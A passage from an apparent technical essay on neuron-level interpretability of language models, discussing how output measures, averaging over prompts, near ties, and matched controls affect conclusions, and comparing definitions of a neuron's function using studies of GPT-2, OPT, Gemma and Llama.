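The sign of an intervention's effect can depend on the output measure. Suppose a write changes the logits of "tea", "coffee" and "milk" from 1, 2 and 0 to 1.5, 3 and 0.

| Measure | Before | After | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "tea" | 1 | 1.5 | up |
| Logit of "tea" minus "coffee" | −1 | −1.5 | down |
| Logit of "tea" minus "milk" | 1 | 1.5 | up |
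| Probability of "tea" | 0.245 | 0.175 | down |

These results are all correct, but results from a paper that uses the first measure can't be compared with results from one that uses the last. A researcher who records the logits of all the likely tokens can calculate any of the other measures later.

A logit difference also doesn't show which token's logit moved. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested questions that need an intermediate fact, such as who killed the father of The Lion King's main character, where the intermediate fact is "Simba" and the answer is "Scar". Patching one group of twelve neurons from a question about the main character raised the intermediate token's logit by a median of 4.1 and lowered the answer's by 3.7. Zeroing a different group raised the intermediate token's logit by 2.7 and lowered the answer's by 5.4. The two interventions changed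 the difference by similar amounts, but zeroing seems to work more by suppressing the answer. Part of this contrast could be a shift shared by all tokens' logits.

Measuring the difference between two tokens can also miss a change in the model's answer to a third token. When asked where the painter of the Mona Lisa was born, Qwen3-1.7B answered "Italy", but it answered "France" when a group of neurons was set to zero. The measurement compared only "Italy" and "Leonardo", so it couldn't have revealed the change to "France".

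### Averaging over prompts

An average of zero can mean that a neuron has no effect, or that it has large effects in opposite directions. Here are the effects of three imaginary neurons on the log-odds of one token over another, in nats:

| Neuron | Four prompts | Average | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | +2, −2, +2, −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Third | +0.5, +0.5, +0.5, +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |

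Someone who ranked these neurons by their average effect would choose the third and miss the second. This could easily happen with real data. In Huang and Liu's comparison of 17 with 15, the median effects in the two ranges were almost equal and opposite, so their average is only −0.004.

Rankings differ in whether they allow this cancellation. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging over prompts, partly to avoid it. Yao and colleagues average signed RelP scores and look for neurons with large positive values, so they could miss a neuron that supports the correct verb after singular subjects but opposes it after plural ones. This is reasonable for finding neurons that reliably support agreement, but the resulting list can't be used to estimate how common sign changes are.

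Huang and Liu ranked neurons by two scores. One averages signed values over prompts, so positive and negative values can cancel, while the other, based on gradients, combines absolute values. Their layer-29 neuron ranked first on the gradient score but 31st on the signed one, too low to make the list of candidates. The two scores also measure different outputs, so cancellation may not be the only reason for the difference in rank.

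Random error inflates the average size of an effect, because errors can't cancel once their signs are removed. If a neuron has no effect and the measurements have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average size will still be about 0.08. The signed average, the average size and the individual effects are all useful. If the signs seem to depend on some feature of the context, the researcher should test that grouping on new prompts, since noisy results can always be sorted into positive and negative groups afterwards.

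The measure and the averaging can also interact. Suppose there are two possible tokens and two contexts:

| Context | Log-odds before and after | Change in log-odds | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 → 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.122 |
| Second | 6 → 4 | −2.0 | −0.016 |
| Average | | −0.75 | +0.053 |

The neuron's average effect on the log-odds and its average effect on the probability have opposite signs, although the two measures move together in each context. This is possible because the average change in probability gives more weight to contexts where the probability is near one half, while the average change in log-odds weights all contexts equally.

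### Near ties and the selection of striking cases

An intervention changes the model's answer only if it moves the output past a tie, so the same effect can change the answer on one prompt but not on another. Huang and Liu's dose lowered the log-odds of 7 over 5 by 0.420 nat on the near-tied prompt where the answer changed from 17 to 15. On a held-out prompt, a 5% larger dose lowered them by a similar 0.360 nat, but 7 started so far ahead that the answer stayed 17.

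A near tie also makes it easier for many different interventions to change the answer. In the Lion King experiments and others like it, the model's starting lead predicted whether two non-overlapping sets of neurons could each produce the change. This was possible in 13 of the 15 cases with a lead below 4 logits and in 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. The cut-off was chosen after some of the results were known, so the exact contrast is uncertain. Reporting the starting lead together with the size and sign of the effect avoids most of the problem.

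Selecting neurons for their large effects can also create a false sign change. If 1,000 neurons have no effect and each is measured with a random error of 0.1 nat, the highest result will typically be about +0.3 nat. On new prompts, the same neuron is as likely to have a negative result as a positive one. If it is negative, a researcher who trusted the first result would conclude that the neuron's effect depends on the prompt. Choosing neurons on one set of prompts and estimating their effects using only another set prevents this.

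### Controls with the same size of write

Control neurons help show whether an effect is specific to the neuron under study, but many controls are much weaker interventions. Huang and Liu compared zeroing their selected neurons with zeroing 100 random neurons whose output directions had similar lengths. The largest increase in 17's share from any random neuron was 0.003. But zeroing a neuron removes its write, which is its activation times its output direction. If the selected neuron has an activation of −10 and the control has one of −0.1, zeroing the selected neuron removes a write about 100 times longer. Huang and Liu acknowledge that this comparison doesn't match the writes.

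Their later test did match them, and the result is less clear. The layer-29 neuron's average effect on 17 against 23 was 0.64 nat on the original prompts and 0.53 on the new ones, compared with about 0.06 for the control. But the control also moved the log-odds in the direction predicted for the selected neuron at 20 of 36 doses, and clearly in the opposite direction at only 2. The other 14 effects were too small to count. Correctly predicting the sign is therefore weaker evidence than the difference in size.

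Unequal change sizes also affect the comparison of attention heads. Replacing the output of a control head changed the log-odds of 7 over 5 by less than 0.0001 nat, compared with 0.153 nat for head 26, but the control's output changed only 4.4% as much as head 26's. If the effect grew in proportion, an equal change to the control's output would have an effect of at most about 0.002 nat, still far below head 26's. The difference in size therefore probably isn't the main reason for the gap, although only a matched control could confirm this.

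A matched control is especially useful when the selected neuron's effect changes sign between contexts. If the effects of same-length writes from several other neurons in the layer change sign in the same contexts, the reversal probably reflects how later layers or the output measure respond to many different writes in those contexts. If they don't, the reversal more likely depends on the direction in which the selected neuron writes.

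## What a neuron's function is when its effect varies

A neuron may raise a token's probability in one context and lower it in another. If the difference isn't a measurement artifact, whether the neuron's function has changed depends on how "function" is defined. Researchers rarely define the word, but their methods suggest four definitions.

| The neuron's function is | What a change of sign means |
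|---|---|
| its fixed write | Either the activation changed sign, or other components caused the change |
| its average total effect | At least one context departs from the usual effect |
| a rule from context to effect | The function is the same if the rule predicts the change |
| its role in a circuit for one task | The role differs, or the same role requires opposite effects |

Huang and Liu's layer-29 neuron shows how far these answers can differ. Setting the neuron to zero made 17 less likely relative to 15 when the range was 1–30, and more likely when the range was 1–40. If the function is the fixed write, it was the same in both ranges, and later layers probably contributed to the reversal. If the function is the average effect, it is almost zero over the two ranges. A rule would have to predict the sign from the range, including for ranges not used to find the rule. A circuit researcher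 could treat the two ranges as separate tasks and give the neuron a role in each.

### The fixed write

Geva and colleagues' lists of promoted tokens fit this account. Gurnee and colleagues extended the approach to the tokens a neuron suppresses. They compared each neuron's output direction with every token's unembedding and looked at the shape of the resulting distribution.

Late-layer neurons often had one of three kinds of effect on the logits. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens, such as the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years, and barely affect the rest. Suppression neurons lower the logits of such a set, for example tokens containing an opening parenthesis. Partition neurons divide the vocabulary in two, for example by promoting tokens that begin with a space and suppressing the others.

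In five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random starting weights, prediction neurons became steadily more common from halfway through the network until near the end, where suppression neurons became much more common. Five Pythia models showed largely the same pattern. But Gurnee and colleagues drew the clearest examples from neurons that activate on the same inputs in every training run, which made up only about 1.3% of the neurons in one GPT-2 Medium model.

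The fixed write best describes late neurons because few layers remain that could change its effect. GPT-2 also uses GELU, so every large activation is positive and every large write points in the direction of v. In a gated model, large activations can have either sign, so "suppresses years" would be true for only one sign.

Even in GPT-2, the contexts in which a neuron activates can suggest the wrong sign for its effect. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that suppression neurons activate far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. A neuron that lowers the logits of years therefore activates most often just before a year, so someone who saw only its activations might conclude that it predicts years. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that these neurons activate when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that they work with prediction neurons to produce a better-calibrated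 estimate. They based this explanation on weights and activations and didn't test it with an intervention.

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found a different kind of suppression in the first half of the layers of OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They looked for neurons that detect particular tokens. For each of these neurons, one to five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations, and the neuron activates at least 95% of the time when one of them appears. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons.

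Voita and colleagues studied neurons in OPT that activate on particular tokens. In more than 80% of these neurons, the output direction points away from the tokens that trigger the neuron. For example, one neuron in layer 10 activates on "school" and its variants, and its output direction promotes "girl", "boy" and "district" but suppresses "school". OPT uses ReLU, which never outputs negative values, so the neuron can never write in the opposite direction. They conclude that the model uses these neurons to remove the current token from the residual stream while adding candidates for the next one.

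This evidence comes from reading the neurons' weights, without ablating the neurons. It is good evidence about what the neurons add to and remove from the residual stream, but weaker evidence about how they affect the prediction, because more than half of the model's layers come after these neurons and can change their effect. A neuron that removes "school" from the residual stream doesn't necessarily make "school" less likely as the next word.

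### The average total effect

Another option is to measure the neuron's effect after later layers have responded to it, and average that effect over many contexts. The Jacobian lens does this for vectors in the residual stream. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) to find the concepts that a model is, as MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) puts it, "poised to verbalize". Applied to a neuron's output direction, the lens would give one list of tokens, as the fixed write does, but the list would also account for the typical response of later layers.

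*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) also studies indirect effects, in a model that represents images and text as vectors in a shared space. It measures the part of each neuron's effect that passes through later attention heads and then directly to the output. For each neuron, this effect was significant in fewer than 2% of images, and a single direction in the shared space approximated it well. That direction often combined unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars.

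This suggests that one description per neuron may be enough, with two qualifications. An average over all images would be close to zero for such a selective neuron, so the average should cover only the images where the neuron matters. The measurement also leaves out the neuron's effects through later MLP layers, which caused most of the variation between contexts in Huang and Liu's experiments.

### How often effects share one direction

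In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent total effects are for learned features rather than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is a feature, and its coefficient in the sum is analogous to a neuron's activation.

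They used three autoencoders trained on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In each context where a feature was active, they ran the rest of the model twice, once from the autoencoder's full reconstruction of the state and once from the same reconstruction with that feature removed. The difference between the two sets of logits is the effect of removing the feature. Using the reconstruction in both runs keeps the autoencoder's errors out of the comparison. They kept up to 64 contexts per feature and classified only features with at least eight usable effects.

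The coefficient was positive in every context tested, so each removal changed the stream in the same direction. Any difference in the direction of the effects must therefore have come from later computation.

To compare contexts, Hoang and colleagues scaled every effect to length 1 and calculated the cosine similarity between each pair. Let c be the average similarity over all pairs and n the number of contexts. Their definitions imply that the average direction accounts for this share of the total squared length:

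share = c + (1 − c)/n

With 64 contexts, the share is 90% when the average similarity is 0.9 but only 21% when it is 0.2. In the second case, the average effect poorly predicts the effect in any one context.

They then tested whether each feature's effects shared one direction, pointed both ways along one line, formed several clusters, or lay in a space with few dimensions, starting with the simplest pattern. To find clusters, they fitted a statistical model of groups of directions, with a penalty for each extra group. Every group had to carry at least 10% of the fitted weight, and the grouping had to stay stable when they resampled the contexts.

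They studied features that help the model recall which country a city is in, and features that are active in tasks where the prompt supplies most of the needed information, such as copying a word that followed an earlier pattern. The table combines features from the three autoencoders and counts a feature once for each task in which it appears.

| Pattern of effects | City–country features | In-context features |
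|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | 25 | 3 |
| Both ways along one line | 14 | 0 |
| Several clusters | 12 | 0 |
| Few dimensions, including weaker cases | 2,032 | 3 |
| Spread over many dimensions | 2,589 | 74 |
| No supported pattern | 5,960 | 159 |
| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

Only about one in 400 city–country features had a single direction of effect. Pure reversals were even rarer, which suggests that when the effect of a fixed write varies, it usually moves to other tokens instead of just changing sign. Huang and Liu's neuron fits this, since its effects on the numbers 10 to 19 were nearly unrelated between the two ranges. But more than half of the features matched none of the patterns, so the counts are small partly because the tests were strict.

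A feature can also fail the test for a shared direction and still have a stable effect on one token. Suppose a feature changes the logits of "tea", "coffee" and "milk" by (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 0) in three contexts. The average cosine similarity is 1/3, yet the logit of "tea" always rises by 1. The test covers the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't measure how often the effect on a particular token changes sign.

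The in-context features were important for performance even though their effects varied so much. In one autoencoder, removing nine of them together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on a task of matching words to labels given in the prompt. Removing similarly active features chosen at random left accuracy at 93.6% on average. Hoang and colleagues point out that a feature that helps with copying has to support different tokens when the word to be copied changes.

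The basic argument also applies to neurons, since each one writes along a fixed direction, but the proportions may differ. Most neurons can have negative activations, which would produce more reversals along one line, and neurons in late layers have fewer layers after them. The results also come from only one layer of one model.

Huang and Liu's average similarities for the total effect are 0.66, 0.53 and 0.78. If these averages cover all pairs of the seven ranges, the formula gives shares of roughly 71%, 60% and 81%. An average would therefore describe these neurons fairly well, at least for first digits and when the activation is held at a common value.

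### A rule from context to effect

A researcher can also treat the variation as part of the neuron's function. The neuron's description then states what in the context determines its effect, and should predict any change in the effect's sign.

Several descriptions from earlier sections have this form. Gerstner and Schütze's conditional enrichment neurons strengthen the residual stream's existing component along one direction, so their direct effect reverses when that component reverses. Ahmad and colleagues described later units' contributions as straight-line functions of an earlier signal. An entropy neuron that lengthens the residual stream vector lowers the probability of the leading token and raises the probabilities of unlikely ones.

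Entropy neurons also show why a rule can describe a neuron's function better than a label. Gurnee and colleagues found that increasing the activation of one such neuron usually raised entropy but sometimes lowered it, and they suspected the mechanism was more complicated. The exceptions could be contexts in which the neuron's output reduces the norm of the residual stream, but Gurnee and colleagues didn't test this.

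Describing Hoang and colleagues' in-context features also seems to require a rule, such as "supports the word to be copied", but the researchers didn't test one directly. A direct test would change only the word to be copied and check whether the feature's effect moves to the new word. If the effect moved elsewhere, the rule would be wrong, even if the feature was important for accuracy.

### A role in a circuit

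A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for the model's behaviour on a particular task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* describes neurons by their roles in such circuits. It found that about 100 neurons were enough to control Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour on subject–verb agreement.

They chose the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences per task and tested them on 40 others. The paired sentences differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, as in "The parents" and "The parent". The measure m is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the other form. To test a circuit, they replaced every neuron outside it with its average activation and calculated:

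faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m in the full model − m with everything ablated)

Faithfulness is 0.9 if the correct verb leads by 4 in the full model, by 3.6 with only the circuit intact and by 0 with everything ablated. Another experiment ablated only the circuit, which should remove the lead if the circuit contains all the neurons that matter.

To choose the neurons, they multiplied the change in each neuron's activation between the paired sentences by the slope of m. The sign of this score shows whether the neuron supports agreement. It can stay the same even when the neuron's effect on a particular verb reverses. For example, suppose each unit of activation raises the logit of "has" relative to "have" by 0.3, and the activation is 2 higher for a singular subject than for a plural one.

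| Subject | Difference in activation from the paired sentence | Slope of correct verb minus wrong verb | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | +2 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| Plural | −2 | −0.3 | +0.6 |

The neuron favours "has" in one sentence and "have" in the other, but its role in the task is the same. Most of the paper's highest-ranked neurons had positive scores, but some had negative ones. In sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", scores at the noun just before the verb ranged from +0.516 to −0.138, so some neurons in the circuit appear to work against agreement.

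In addition problems, a neuron's activation and its attribution can change sign separately. Here the researchers measured each neuron's contribution to the sum of the five highest logits. The table gives averages for sums with a particular last digit.

| Neuron | Last digit of the sum | Sign of activation | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 28, neuron 10436 | 7 | negative | +1.70% |
| Layer 28, neuron 10436 | 6 | positive | +0.36% |
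| Layer 31, neuron 9428 | 5 | positive | +0.50% |
| Layer 31, neuron 9428 | 6 | negative | −1.17% |

Neuron 10436 supports the leading tokens whether its activation is positive or negative, probably because the leading tokens differ between the two cases and the opposite writes favour different digits. Neuron 9428 supports them with one sign and opposes them with the other. These scores don't measure the change in the correct answer's probability, because they combine five logits and could include a shift shared by all tokens.

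The researchers also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with high attribution and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful. These formed six groups of two to six neurons, including groups for "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in ways that fit their supposed roles. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. Scaling the "state" group didn't change the top answer, so its role is less certain. The researchers chose the factor for each group, and some factors would push activations far outside their natural range. The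 tests therefore show that the five groups can control the answer, but are weaker evidence of how much each one normally contributes.

The "Texas" group contains only two neurons, one with a negative activation and one with a positive one. Multiplying both activations by 2 strengthens both writes, whereas adding the same positive dose to both would strengthen the positive neuron's write and weaken the negative neuron's. Neurons in the same role can thus respond in opposite ways to the same dose because their activations differ in sign, not because of context.

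### Objections and replies

If a neuron's function is defined by its fixed write, even neurons that do nothing have one. In some layers of the largest OPT model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated on over 20 million tokens of text, yet each has an output direction and a list of promoted tokens. Such lists also fail to identify entropy neurons, which barely change the relative logits. A defender of this definition could reply that the write is all a neuron itself contributes, and that a token list is only one way to interpret it. Comparing v with the directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, or with those that a later attention head reads, does reveal entropy neurons and neurons that switch heads off. The reply is less convincing when the effect depends on many later neurons at once, as with Quirke and colleagues' German neuron.

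The average total effect depends on which contexts are averaged. Judging by the median effects, zeroing Huang and Liu's neuron would change the log-odds of 17 over 15 by an average of about −0.74 nat with three times as many 1–30 prompts as 1–40 prompts, and about +0.73 nat with the proportions reversed. If the contexts are representative, the average is the single prediction with the smallest expected squared error for a new context. Reporting how much the effects vary around the average would show how accurate that prediction is likely to be.

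A rule can fit any set of results if it has enough conditions. A rule such as "favours 17 over 15 in one range but not in another" only restates the data. Testing a rule requires predicting effects in new contexts and changing the part of the context named in the rule. Ahmad and colleagues did some of this by predicting contributions at doses they hadn't used to fit their lines, though only for one task. Like any description based on total effects, even a successful rule describes the later layers as well as the neuron, so retraining those layers could change the rule.

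A neuron's role in a circuit depends on the task, the output measure and which neurons researchers exclude. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* excluded twelve neurons when tracing circuits because they appeared in every dataset and at many token positions. This makes the circuits easier to interpret, but a neuron that is always active can still matter. A neuron's role in one task may also be no guide to what it does elsewhere. But many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, so they may have no single function for a task-based description to miss. Some roles also extend beyond one task. In one of Hoang and colleagues' autoencoders, ten features were selected for copying words or matching them to labels. Four of them were active in both tasks, and none of the ten was among the features selected for recalling countries.
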